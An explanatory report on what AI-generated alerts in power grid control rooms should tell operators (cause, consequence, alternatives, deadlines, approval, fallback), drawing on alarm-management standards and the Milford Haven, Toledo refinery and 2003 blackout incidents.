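# Designing AI alerts for power control rooms: condition, consequence, alternatives and approval

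## What a control room alert has to tell the operator

An alarm in a power control room is a sound, a flashing symbol or a line of text that warns the operators of an electricity grid that equipment has failed or a measurement has gone outside its limits, and that they must respond. Most are bare alarms, which contain only the name of a device, its state and perhaps a priority. The operator still has to find out what caused the alarm, how long there is to act and who must approve any action.

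Grid companies have begun to look to artificial intelligence for help with that work. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes decision-support systems that use machine learning to give operators real-time recommendations. A message from such a system can include a forecast, a deadline and a proposed action, so it can be wrong in ways that a bare alarm cannot.

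### The room and its operators

A transmission grid carries power at high voltage from power stations to towns and large customers. Its operators keep generation equal to demand and every line and transformer within its rating. When a line carries too much power, a protective relay disconnects it and the power moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn until a whole region loses supply.

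*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical mid-sized control room in the United States, where a lead operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor work at banks of screens and a wallboard displays a diagram of the network. Little of the work is automated. The operators open and close switches by remote control or send a crew to crank them by hand, and they coordinate with crews and other control centres by voice.

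Operators first try actions that cost nothing, such as switching a line in or out, connecting equipment that raises or lowers the voltage, or changing a generator's voltage setting. Next they try actions that cost money, such as starting a generator, changing the output of one already running, or holding back wind and solar power. Load shedding, which means deliberately cutting customers off, is the last resort. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that switching a line takes effect quickly, while starting a power station can take a few hours. An operator who decides late therefore has fewer actions to choose from.

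Operators' backgrounds vary by country. In the United States, according to Anderson and colleagues, they usually start out on line and substation crews, or running reactors and shipboard power in the navy. They are sceptical of new technology and expect extreme consistency from it. At RTE, the French transmission company, Marot, Rozier and colleagues describe highly trained engineers who get little help in making decisions. They look for solutions mostly by hand and check them in a simulator. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed Nordic grid operators. The 15 who answered regarded automation as essential but worried about its reliability, stress and the skills it would demand. Past experience of too many tools and outdated systems had made some of them hesitant. Fifteen people are too few to generalise from, though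 Anderson and colleagues also found American operators wary of new technology.

Control room operators also do not act alone. North America has about 180 transmission operators, the companies or agencies that run the lines, and 18 reliability coordinators, each of which watches a whole region and can give the transmission operators binding instructions. According to Anderson and colleagues, when a study predicts an overload, the control room operator usually finds the cause, works out possible steps, tests them against the present state of the grid and other possible failures, and then submits the plan to the coordinator for review and approval.

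### From the substation to the screen

The supervisory control and data acquisition system, or SCADA, brings voltages, power flows and switch positions from substations to the control room and carries the operators' switching commands back. Even a small or mid-sized company receives thousands of measurements every few seconds. Some are late, wrong or missing, so a program called a state estimator computes the most likely condition of the entire network from the available data, as IEEE's *Transmission Operation* explains.

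The energy management system combines SCADA with the state estimator and other analysis programs. The most important of those programs for daily work is contingency analysis. A contingency is the loss of a line, generator or other element that the grid should be able to survive. The program removes elements from a computer model of the grid, one at a time or sometimes in credible pairs, and calculates whether anything else would then exceed its limits. North American rules require an assessment of this kind every 30 minutes, and Anderson and colleagues report that most utilities run one every five minutes. A single run for the western half of the continent can involve more than 9,000 cases.

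The control room's own systems can also fail. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, collects reports of these failures. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* refers to a review of 521 events affecting energy management systems between October 2013 and April 2019. Companies reported them voluntarily, so the true number may be higher. An operator therefore has to ask whether the data behind any message are still arriving.

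### How a threshold alarm arises

The most widely used definition of an alarm comes from ISA-18.2, a standard that the International Society of Automation (ISA) wrote for refineries, chemical plants and similar industries. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) reproduces it. Under this definition, an alarm is a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator to an abnormal condition, such as an equipment failure or a process deviation, that needs a prompt response. Each part of the definition excludes something. According to *Alarm Management*, a guide from the safety consultancy exida, a notice meant for a maintenance technician is not an alarm, and neither is a message that a pump has stopped if it was supposed to stop.

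Alford (2019), in *Applying Alarm Management*, describes the basic alarm as a trigger value, usually with a delay or a deadband, and no further logic. Suppose an engineer sets a battery's low-charge alarm at 20 percent, with a ten-second delay and a two-point deadband. The alarm sounds if the charge stays below 20 percent for ten seconds, and it clears only once the charge has risen above 22 percent. The delay prevents a single bad reading from setting off the alarm, and the deadband stops it from sounding and clearing repeatedly when the charge hovers around 20 percent.

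The operator then acknowledges the alarm, generally by pressing a key or clicking on it. This confirms that the operator has seen the message, but does not authorise any action or repair any fault.

Anyone can check a rule this simple by comparing the reading with the limit, but those two numbers contain nothing about the rest of the grid. ISA includes the consequence, the operator's action and the priority among the things engineers must determine when they design an alarm. *Avoid the Domino Effect*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, also lists the time available to respond among the items that a plant records in its master alarm database. So part of what the operator needs may already be in writing, but somebody wrote it before the event, for one alarm considered by itself. A battery supplying 80 megawatts (MW) runs down about ten times as fast as the same battery supplying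 8 MW, so no single response time in a database can be right for both.

Adding more alarms does not fill the gap, because the operator still has to work out how the alarms and data are connected. Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022) observe in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* that upgrades to protection and control equipment have typically brought a vast increase in the alarms and data sent to the control room.

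### How an AI recommendation differs

An AI recommendation is one or more actions that an AI system proposes and a person decides on. A decision-support tool is software that analyses a situation and proposes actions but does not carry them out. Such tools are still rare in control rooms. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that few if any machine-learning programs for contingency analysis had reached control rooms, because a grid's layout changes constantly, which makes valid training difficult. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) names GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room.

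A threshold alarm reports a measurement that has already crossed a line, while a recommendation concerns the future and so rests on a forecast or a model. Operators have relied on one form of prediction, contingency analysis, for years. It compares the grid before and after a failure and assumes that the transition between the two is stable. Anderson and colleagues warn that this assumption may be false, and that users often neglect or misunderstand such limitations. Users are unlikely to make these mistakes less often with a newer tool, whose workings are harder to inspect than those of a long-established one built on known physics.

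AI brings further kinds of error, which *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* describes for industrial control systems of every sort. Nine cyber security and law enforcement agencies from seven countries, led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, published this guidance in December 2025. A model can drift, growing less accurate as the plant or its data move away from what the model learned from. It can raise false alarms that distract operators and lead to further mistakes. Its reasoning may be too obscure for anyone to diagnose a fault. It can also hallucinate, producing a plausible but false statement. Because of hallucination, the agencies advise that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems.

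Threshold alarms can also be false, because a sensor fails or an engineer chooses a poor limit, but a forecast takes more information to check. To check a forecast that a battery will last 86 minutes, an operator needs the present charge, the expected demand and the method that combined them. The alert can read just as fluently when any of the three is wrong. Marot, Rozier and colleagues therefore want an assistant to display its uncertainty together with the probable cause, such as missing data or a poor weather forecast. An operator who knows that the wind forecast is the main source of uncertainty might wait for the next forecast or plan for the bad case.

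An alarm alone leaves the operator to choose an action, whereas a recommendation supplies one, and a busy operator may simply accept it. Accepting a system's advice when it is wrong is called over-reliance. Marot, Rozier and colleagues fear that persuasive recommendations would also erode the expertise operators need when the system fails, and CISA and ASD's ACSC add that an operator who depends on an AI can miss whatever the AI misses. Both warnings are based on experience with automation elsewhere, and neither document measures how often grid operators accept bad advice. Rejecting good advice, or under-reliance, is also an error. Leyli-abadi and colleagues favour presenting several options with the evidence for and against each, because they think a simple choice between accepting and rejecting encourages both errors.

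### The questions an operator must answer

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In a theory published in 1995, the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into perception, comprehension and projection. NERC's *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017), a voluntary guideline, applies these three levels to the grid.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the levels with an example from a training model of a fictitious grid, in which three parallel lines join two substations. The operator perceives that the third line is out of service and that the other two are each at about 70 percent of their limit. The operator comprehends that these two are now carrying the load of all three, and projects that if either one fails, the other will have to carry roughly 140 percent of its limit and will disconnect. The contingency analysis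 program calculates an overload of 34.8 percent, close to the operator's mental estimate of 40 percent. Both lines are still within their limits, so a threshold alarm set at those limits would not sound.

An operator needs to know what is happening, what will follow and when, and what can be done about it. These three questions have a long history in the study of control rooms. Marot, Kelly and colleagues base their design for future control rooms on Jens Rasmussen's decision ladder, a model of the steps from an alert to an action: observe, diagnose the state of the system, predict the consequences, evaluate the options, define the task, plan the procedure and execute it. Novices go through every step, while experts skip steps because they recognise the situation and know what usually works. Anderson and colleagues describe the same habit using the psychologist Gary Klein's research on firefighters,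 who think of one option, imagine carrying it out, and consider another only if the first looks inadequate.

A recommendation is useful because it gives experts a first option to test, which fits how they already work. It is also risky, because if they skip the test, nothing prompts them to look for a second option. This is a reason to include an alternative in the message, along with what each action would achieve and how long it takes.

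An alert should show how long remains until the problem is expected and also the latest decision time, which is the last moment at which a decision still leaves time for approval and for the action to take effect. Marot, Rozier and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an operator, at 7:00, sees two problems in the forecast. The first is expected around 8:30, and its one remedy takes so long to arrange that the operator has only a couple of minutes to start it. The second is expected around 9:00 and has three available remedies. The operator may do best to wait on the second problem, since a simulation at 8:00 could show that it has gone away. The difference in latest decision times matters much more here than the half hour between the two forecast problems.

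The decision ladder ends in execution, but control room operators often need someone else's agreement before they can act. The fourth question is therefore who must agree. Approval is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, that an action may go ahead. An approval requirement specifies who that person is, the deadline for their answer and what happens if nobody answers. Marot, Kelly and colleagues would keep manual confirmation for decisions that are not trivial, but they allow that designers might omit it where the response must be very fast and an automated process has continuously produced the expected outcome.

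Last, the operator has to know what will be in control, and what data it will use, if approval comes late or not at all, the AI stops working, or its inputs are missing. This part of the alert is called the fallback status. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell infrastructure companies to build in a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how poor an AI's output must be before they switch.

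The closest template comes from Marot, Rozier and colleagues, who propose that each task on an operator's screen show the problem, its priority, the time left, the context, related events, the people involved, the available actions and their expected effect. This list covers the first three questions well and partly covers the fourth by naming people, but it omits what happens if nobody acts. Their paper is a design proposal and reports no trial with operators, and NERC based its guideline on the industry's experience and judgement. The five questions are therefore a reasoned account of what operators need, not evidence that a message answering all five leads to better decisions.

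### One event, two messages

The following example is invented. A battery installation is supplying part of a grid, its charge is falling, and at ten past two in the afternoon a threshold alarm appears:

> BATTERY 2 LOW CHARGE

An AI system with access to the same data, and to a forecast of demand, could send this:

> As of 14:10, a line trip has left Battery 2 supplying 80 MW to the area. The battery will reach its minimum charge in about 86 minutes (range 77 to 94), after which 80 MW of demand will go unsupplied. The AI recommends starting the gas turbine, which needs 30 minutes. The alternative is a contracted 40 MW cut in demand, which needs 10 minutes' notice. The shift manager must approve the turbine start, and the request must go out by 14:47. The AI will not start anything without approval. Automatic load shedding stays armed.

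From the bare alarm, the operator knows that something is happening to Battery 2 but cannot tell whether the battery has been working as planned and is due for a recharge, or is the only thing keeping an area supplied. The first line of the full message resolves this by naming the cause, a line trip (the sudden automatic disconnection of a line).

The second line gives what follows and when. Its range matters as much as its central figure, because the 14:47 deadline is based on the early end, 77 minutes, minus the turbine's half hour and an allowance for the approval. An operator who read only "86 minutes" might think there was more than an hour to decide, when there are only 37 minutes.

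The third line lists the two possible actions, using the turbine or cutting demand. Cutting demand relies on customers who have agreed in advance to use less, and it replaces only half of what the battery supplies. But it needs far less notice, so it remains possible after it is too late to be sure the turbine will be ready in time. Both facts matter to the choice, and a message that gave only the recommendation would omit them.

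The fourth line states who must agree, and the operator needs to be able to tell acknowledgement from approval. Suppose the operator acknowledges the message at 14:11 and turns to another problem. The message stops flashing, but nobody has told the shift manager and the turbine stands idle. Using one button for both, or making the two look alike, makes this mistake more likely.

The last line covers what happens without approval. The AI will not start the turbine, and automatic equipment stands ready to disconnect customers if the supply falls short. The operator needs both facts, because one might otherwise assume that the AI will act if nobody objects, or that a missed deadline leaves the grid with no protection. However, this line deals only with a missing approval. If the AI or its data link failed at 14:20, the message could stay on the screen and its 86 minutes would still look current.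 A careful reader might notice the problem from the time at the top, but a visible warning that the forecast has stopped updating would be better.

A drawback of the full message is its length, about 80 words compared with the alarm's four. Marot, Rozier and colleagues advise that an assistant should use as few words as possible and, in tense situations, interrupt less often, write more briefly and be easier to dismiss. An operator with one failing battery has time for the half minute it takes to read 80 words. Twenty such messages at once would take ten minutes, more than a quarter of the time available for the battery.

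## Alarm floods: the 1994 Milford Haven refinery explosion and the rules that followed

On 24 July 1994, two control room operators at Texaco's oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in about 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, before part of the refinery exploded. An alarm flood is a period like this, when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. Engineers have since written detailed rules for preventing alarm floods, and many of these engineers would repair the alarms before adding any AI.

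### The explosion at Milford Haven

A thunderstorm disturbed several of the refinery's units that morning, and lightning started a fire at the unit that distils crude oil. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Operators tried to steady it for about five hours, while liquid kept flowing into a column whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The column filled, and liquid escaped through its relief valves towards the flare, which burns off unwanted gas. A drum on the way to the flare overfilled, a pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped. They exploded at 13:23, injuring 26 people, none seriously.

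The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the explosion and described several contributing failures in its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The refinery had maintained its plant and instruments poorly and had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The control room's screens gave no overview of the process, and the large number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

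The lack of an overview mattered because the alarms and the valve indicator each covered only a small part of the plant. An operator who could see the flows into and out of the column side by side might have noticed that nothing was leaving it, regardless of what the valve indicator showed.

Priorities did little to help operators choose among the alarms. HSE found that 87 percent of the system's 2,040 alarms had high priority, though many only conveyed information. The explosion had many causes, so nobody can say whether fewer alarms would have prevented it. The operators might still have trusted the false valve reading.

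### Why a flood defeats bare alarms

One fault can set off many alarms, because equipment in many places reacts to it and each measurement has its own limit. Suppose a transformer fails at a substation. Its protective relay operates, the breakers on both sides open, and the voltage drops on the lines it fed. The current in the neighbouring transformer rises past its limit, and a battery charger that has lost its supply reports a fault. The operator now has six accurate alarms, but none shows that the transformer's failure caused them all. The alarms may also appear out of order, because substations report to the control room at slightly different times.

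A disturbance in a nuclear plant, such as a reactor trip, often produces hundreds of alarms in the first several minutes, according to *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003) by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). EPRI is an American research organisation that works for utilities.

An alarm that reports only a condition can be adequate when it arrives alone, because the operator has time to work out the consequence and the alternatives. In a flood, the operator would have to do this for every alarm. At the Milford Haven rate, just acknowledging each alarm would leave no time for anything else. If the operator stopped acknowledging them, the list would keep growing, and the important alarm might already have scrolled out of view.

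### The definition and the targets

Three documents now set the usual rules. The first is EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), whose members own and run industrial plants. It was first published in 1999, and the current fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), has an appendix of accident summaries that begins with Milford Haven. The second is ISA-18.2, the American standard that supplied the previous section's definition of an alarm. It dates from 2009. Its 2016 edition is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), and ISA was starting on a third revision in 2022. The third is the international version, IEC 62682, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its second edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), makes only minor technical changes, based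 on ISA's 2016 text.

All three come from the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, and EPRI has adapted their approach for electricity companies. *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices* (Bhatt, Patel and colleagues, 2017), a presentation by EPRI and the utility FirstEnergy, uses the definition to sort every message on an operator's screen. Messages that need action at once or within 30 minutes are alarms. Messages that only help the operator follow the state of the grid go to a separate window, and messages for equipment specialists go straight to those specialists.

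The targets are based on a judgement of how many alarms one person can handle. Bhatt and colleagues give 150 alarms a day as acceptable and 300 as the most an operator can manage. Only 5 percent of alarms should have the highest of three priorities and 80 percent should have the lowest. At Milford Haven, 87 percent were high priority. The usual threshold for a flood is ten alarms in ten minutes. ISA recommends that a system spend less than about 1 percent of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days, according to *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), an accident report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). For the period after a major upset, EEMUA rates 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with". Above 100, operators will very likely stop using the alarm system.

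These numbers are based more on convention than on measurement. An article on high alarm rates in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering compares alarms for a stopped pump and a high tank level. The operator responds to the first by restarting the pump or starting the spare, and can handle several such alarms in ten minutes. A high tank level takes much more diagnosis, so an operator might manage only a few such alarms in an hour. An operator could not keep up with ten tank alarms in ten minutes, but might keep up with ten pump alarms in the same time. Another article in Chemical Engineering recommends the published targets as a starting point but calls for more research on operators to validate them.

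### Alarm rates in grid control rooms

Two American utilities have published figures that can be compared with the targets. Bhatt and colleagues analysed 181 days of alarms from 2016 and 2017 at one FirstEnergy switching desk, which handles part of a transmission grid. The desk averaged 786 alarms a day and received 6,467 on the worst day. Even the quietest day, with 170 alarms, exceeded the acceptable rate. The desk was in alarm flood 26.3 percent of the time.

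The log contained 275,565 alarms, or about 1,520 a day, nearly twice the stated average. That average probably excludes messages that a measurement has returned to normal, since these made up almost half of the log.

*Keeping Up with the Landscape* (Hemmati, Custer and colleagues, 2023) reports that operators at OG&E, an Oklahoma utility, must acknowledge thousands of alarms a day from the distribution network, which delivers power to customers. In January 2023, voltage regulators alone added more than a million entries to the log, but these came and went so fast that they never appeared on the operators' screen. A raw count of log entries can therefore greatly overstate how many alarms an operator sees.

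The FirstEnergy figures are about ten years old, and both companies were looking for an alarm problem when they counted. Their rates may not be typical of other control rooms.

### Rationalising one alarm

In rationalisation, engineers and operators review the alarms one by one, decide whether each is justified, and record its cause, its consequence, the operator's action, the time available and the resulting priority. For example, if the operator's only action would be to pass a message to someone else, ISA suggests that the message could go to another system.

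Hemmati and colleagues describe how OG&E reviewed the alarms from its reclosers. A recloser is an automatic switch on a power line. It opens when it detects a fault, waits briefly and closes again, because many faults, such as a branch brushing the wire, clear by themselves. If the fault persists after several attempts, the recloser stays open, or "locks out". OG&E has two types, one with 57 signals that could raise an alarm and the other with 45. The project team discussed each signal with recloser experts and then checked the priorities with senior operators. Only nine kinds of signal remained as alarms.

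One of the nine is "Device Tripped to Lockout", to which OG&E gave priority A-7. The remaining entries in this table are illustrative.

| Item | Entry in the alarm database |
|---|---|
| Cause | A lasting fault, such as a fallen tree or a broken wire |
| Consequence if ignored | Customers beyond the recloser stay without power |
| Operator action | Send a crew to find the damage; supply as many customers as possible from a neighbouring line |
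| Time available | Depends on who has lost power and whether anyone is in danger |
| Priority | A-7 |

On OG&E's scale, A-8 requires an immediate response and A-6 a response within a day. A-7 requires the operator to analyse the situation immediately to find out how quickly to respond. No single response time would suit every lockout, since one might cut off a few holiday cottages and another a hospital whose own generator has failed. The other eight signals have priority A-6. Under the 30-minute reading of the definition, many of them would not be alarms.

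After all this work, the operator may still see only a line such as this invented one:

> RECLOSER 214 TRIPPED TO LOCKOUT A-7

Operators can see an alarm's priority on the screen, but its cause, its consequence and the action to take remain in the database. IEC sets requirements for documenting rationalisation, but it lists "information linking", which connects an alarm to stored information about it, among the enhanced and advanced methods rather than in basic alarm design. It also sets requirements for alarm response procedures, but operators don't have time to open a separate procedure during a flood. Alarm engineers know about this gap, since EEMUA's guide has a section on displaying response definitions on the screen.

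Displaying the database entry would help a new operator, or an experienced one facing a rare alarm. However, it would list the possible causes without identifying which one triggered the current alarm. Closing the gap therefore requires both showing what the engineers have already written down and calculating what they could not have known in advance.

### The case for fixing the alarms first

Many alarm engineers would start with the existing alarms, and the utilities' figures support that approach. At the FirstEnergy desk, two signals that kept switching on and off accounted for 20 percent of all alarms. Changing a few settings to remove these alarms and the return-to-normal messages would probably eliminate more than half of all messages. FirstEnergy concluded that it was asking operators to decide which alarms to ignore. According to Bhatt and colleagues, a company can move the remaining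 messages that aren't alarms to other windows without replacing or upgrading its energy management system.

OG&E's reductions are larger. Hemmati and colleagues applied the new recloser priorities to the alarm log for the first five months of 2023, before the new screens existed. Alarms from one type of recloser would have fallen by between 60 and 99.4 percent, depending on the month, and alarms from the other by at least 97 percent. In May the first type produced 184,782 alarms, of which 1,057 would have remained. These calculations show how many messages would disappear from the main window, but not whether operators would respond faster or make fewer mistakes.

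Such repairs also avoid the risks of AI described in the previous section, since they involve only fixed rules. An AI system that analyses alarms would benefit from them too, because it has to separate the useful alarms from the same repeated and irrelevant messages. EPRI's *Improving Distribution Control Center Situational Awareness with New Alarm Management Philosophies*, a 2020 proposal for a paid project with utilities, recommends a similar order. Companies first deal with the most troublesome alarms and rationalise the rest, and only later add methods that adjust alarms in real time.

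### A refinery that usually met the targets

The accident at the BP-Husky Toledo refinery in Oregon, Ohio, on 20 September 2022 is a harder test of this case than Milford Haven, because the refinery already measured its alarm rates and used several of the recommended techniques. Naphtha, a light, flammable liquid, overflowed from a tower into a drum meant for fuel gas. Two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, were draining the drum onto the ground when the vapour ignited and killed them.

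According to the CSB, the refinery's alarm rates met ISA's targets in most months of 2022. On the day of the accident, the console that covered these units received 3,712 alarms in 12 hours.

| | Alarms per hour | Time in flood |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended limit | 6 acceptable, 12 at most | under 1% |
| FirstEnergy desk, 2016–17 | 33 | 26.3% |
| Toledo console, January 2022 | 4.85 | 0.18% |
| Toledo console, day of the accident | 254.5 | 68.75% |

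A monthly average can hide a day like this. One percent of a month is about seven hours, so a plant can meet the target even if one operator spends almost a whole shift in an alarm flood. CSB therefore asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, including a peak alarm rate. The refinery's owner has since started tracking every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, and CSB has closed its recommendation to the company.

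The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. It was colour-coded as high priority, but a console operator did not radio the crew outside until 6:17, after a second, higher-level alarm. The console received 55 alarms in those few minutes, and the CSB judges that managing them probably delayed the response.

Another alarm, for high flow into the drum from the gas plant, where the naphtha was overflowing, might have led the operators to the source of the liquid. It was the most frequent alarm in the 75 minutes before the fire and sounded 22 times in one minute at 6:30. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. Earlier, as the tower filled, an operator had shelved its two high-level alarms. Shelving hides an alarm for a set time, and standards permit it so that operators can silence alarms they already know about. In this case, shelving removed two reminders that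 the tower was overfilling. The valve that fed naphtha to the gas plant stayed open until almost 20 minutes after the fire began.

CSB concludes that delays and deadbands would have made the flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have prevented or stopped the flow of naphtha into the drum. But its figures suggest that those two techniques would not have been enough to end the flood. In the last 75 minutes, 203 different alarms sounded 765 times, and the six most frequent accounted for almost half of the total. Even if each of the 203 had sounded only once, the operators would have received an average of 27 every ten minutes, nearly three times the flood threshold and within EEMUA's "hard to cope with" range. Getting below the threshold would have meant removing most of the 203, through rationalisation or logic that suppresses groups of alarms after a known event.

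### Faults nobody foresaw

That kind of suppression requires someone to have foreseen the event. The refinery's new alarm policy, which CSB quotes, allows suppression of "pre-defined groups of alarms" when they are irrelevant and hiding them cannot create a hazard. Engineers can define such a group for the loss of a compressor because they know which alarms will follow, but not for a combination of faults that nobody has imagined. A group defined for one event might also hide the important alarm in another.

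The accident at the Toledo refinery involved both kinds of fault. In 2019 naphtha had taken the same route into the same drum, and the refinery's investigation recommended no lasting measures against it. A rationalisation team that knew of that event could have made a useful fix with little effort by listing "naphtha backing up from the gas plant" as a possible cause of the drum's high-level alarm and "close the naphtha valve" as the action.

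An earlier step in the same accident was much harder to anticipate. In another drum, where water separated from naphtha, an equipment modification had changed the scale on which operators read the water level. Because this change was unintended, nobody had told the operators that water now overflowed into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 69 percent instead of 100. Any alarm limit or written response based on the old scale would have been wrong, even if a team had reviewed it carefully.

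Milford Haven poses the same difficulty. Suppose the overfilling column had a perfectly rationalised high-level alarm that advised opening the outlet valve. The operator would have checked the screen, which showed the valve as already open. An AI system that relied on the same valve signal could have made the same mistake. It might also have had no relevant example to learn from, since a fault that no engineer foresaw may well be missing from the training data too. Unforeseen faults are therefore a limit of alarm management, but they do not show that AI would do better.

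Some floods also consist entirely of necessary alarms. If a storm locks out 30 reclosers in ten minutes, all 30 alarms require immediate analysis, and no review could justify removing them. The operator needs to know which lockouts share a cause and which have cut off power to a hospital. This requires comparing the alarms with one another and with the present state of the grid, whereas rationalisation is done in advance, one alarm at a time. Developers have begun to use AI to group related alarms.

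Liquid that enters a column must either leave it or accumulate, so a program that compares measurements can catch some unforeseen faults. Whether the comparison is a fixed rule or part of an AI system, the alert should report the conflict between the readings even when the cause is unknown. At Milford Haven, it could have reported that the outlet valve showed open but no liquid was leaving the column.

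## An alarm system that failed silently: FirstEnergy and the 2003 blackout

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room in Ohio stopped working. For almost an hour and a half, the operators received no alarms while three of the company's main 345-kilovolt (kV) lines disconnected. They took the silence to mean that the grid was healthy. Shortly after 16:00, the power failure spread beyond Ohio and cut off about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, some of them for four days.

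The main account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), which the two governments commissioned the day after the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) covers the same events in more technical detail. NERC took part in the Task Force's investigation, so the two reports are not independent.

### The afternoon in the control room

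Three other organisations could see parts of FirstEnergy's grid. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, owned one end of a shared line. MISO was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, and PJM was AEP's.

At 14:14 the alarm software stalled while processing one event and never moved on to the next. New data piled up until they overflowed the space set aside for them. At 14:41 the server that ran the alarms failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm software, moved automatically to a backup server. The backup failed 13 minutes later.

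The first 345 kV line, Harding–Chamberlin, touched a tree and disconnected at 15:05 while carrying only 44 percent of its rated power. Its load moved to the remaining lines. Hanna–Juniper hit a tree at 15:32 and Star–South Canton at 15:41. Smaller lines then overloaded, sagged and disconnected one after another. At 16:05:57 the overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnected. The Task Force concludes that load shedding could not have averted the cascade after this point.

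People outside the control room had been calling since 14:32, when AEP asked about a brief disconnection of Star–South Canton five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at the substation, and the operator replied that without any alarms he saw no problem. At about 15:35 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant reported a voltage spike and said "I know something ain't right". The control room operators began to suspect trouble, but thought it was on the local distribution network or somebody else's grid. An operator did not tell the computer staff "I think we've got something seriously sick" until 15:42.

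NERC says the operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm system, although only 88 minutes passed between the last alarm at 14:14 and their first suspicion at 15:42. One operator's log records the loss of alarms at 14:14, but NERC thinks the operator wrote that entry later, using the time of the last alarm.

### Why nobody noticed the silence

According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*, the alarm program failed because two processes gained permission to change the same data at the same moment, an error called a race condition. The corrupted data sent the program into an endless loop. The error could occur only within a window of a few milliseconds, and engineers needed about eight weeks to find it. GE Energy, which made the system, said its customers had run the software for more than three million hours without triggering the error. More testing might not have found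 it, so a control room needs a way to detect that its alarms have failed, whatever the cause.

An alarm system produces a message only when something is wrong, so an empty alarm list can mean either that every measurement is within its limits or that the software has stopped checking them. FirstEnergy's screens looked the same in both cases, so operators could not tell from them whether the alarm software was working.

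Old data also looked current. When both servers were down, the pens on the control room's paper charts kept drawing the last valid measurement as a flat line. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed or reported this. The computer screens, which normally refreshed within three seconds, sometimes took as long as 59 seconds. FirstEnergy also lacked a wall map of the grid that changed as lines went out of service.

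While the alarms were down, FirstEnergy's energy management system still collected valid data for most measurements, could operate switches, and sent accurate information to MISO and AEP. An operator who opened the right screen could have seen that a line was out, so NERC judges that the operators would have been "only partially handicapped" if they had known about the failure. Because they did not know, they had no reason to check, and when people called to report problems, they took the absence of alarms as evidence that the callers were wrong.

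The operators might have noticed the silence itself, since NERC points out that scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived in that time. At the average rate of the FirstEnergy desk in the previous section, whose figures date from 2016 and 2017, an operator would expect about 48 alarms in 88 minutes. On that desk's quietest day, the operator would expect about ten, and a gap of a quarter of an hour would not seem strange. Relying on a person to notice missing alarms is therefore a slow way to detect a failure. FirstEnergy's alarm software had also failed several times before 2003, so the company knew it could fail.

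### What the computer staff knew

The servers did send warnings, but only to the computer support staff. They paged the staff automatically when the substation terminals failed, at 14:41 when the main server failed, and at 14:54 when the backup failed. The staff restarted the main server by 15:08. The investigators found no indication that the staff told the operators about the failure or the restart.

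It is less clear how much the staff understood. According to both reports, they should have realised that losing both servers meant losing the alarms. FirstEnergy told the investigators that its staff did not know about the alarm problem until the operator's call at 15:42. After the restart, they believed they had fixed the fault because the diagnostic program showed every expected process running. The alarm program was running, but it was still frozen. A phone call to ask whether alarms were arriving would probably have exposed the problem.

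Better communication could have removed only part of the delay. According to NERC, the staff could not have known before 14:54 that the alarm functions had failed, because no program checked the alarm software. A call then would have reached the operators 11 minutes before the first 345 kV line disconnected.

When the staff finally discussed the alarms with the control room, the only fix that would work was to shut down and restart the entire system. The operators already thought the grid was precarious and did not want to lose their remaining screens for an unknown time, so the staff left the system running. They might have chosen differently at 14:15, when every major line was in service.

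### What load shedding could have prevented

The Task Force concluded from computer modeling that cutting 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line disconnected at 16:05:57 could have prevented the blackout. The blackout eventually interrupted 61,800 MW, about 40 times as much. Cutting 500 MW before 15:41 might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which was already touching a tree, but the modeling indicates that Sammis–Star would have stayed in service.

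These estimates come from simulations, and the investigators revised them. The Task Force's *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of its November 2003 interim report, put the required amount at 1,500 to 2,500 MW around 15:46 and warned that it might already have been too late by then. In both versions, the required amount grew quickly as lines failed.

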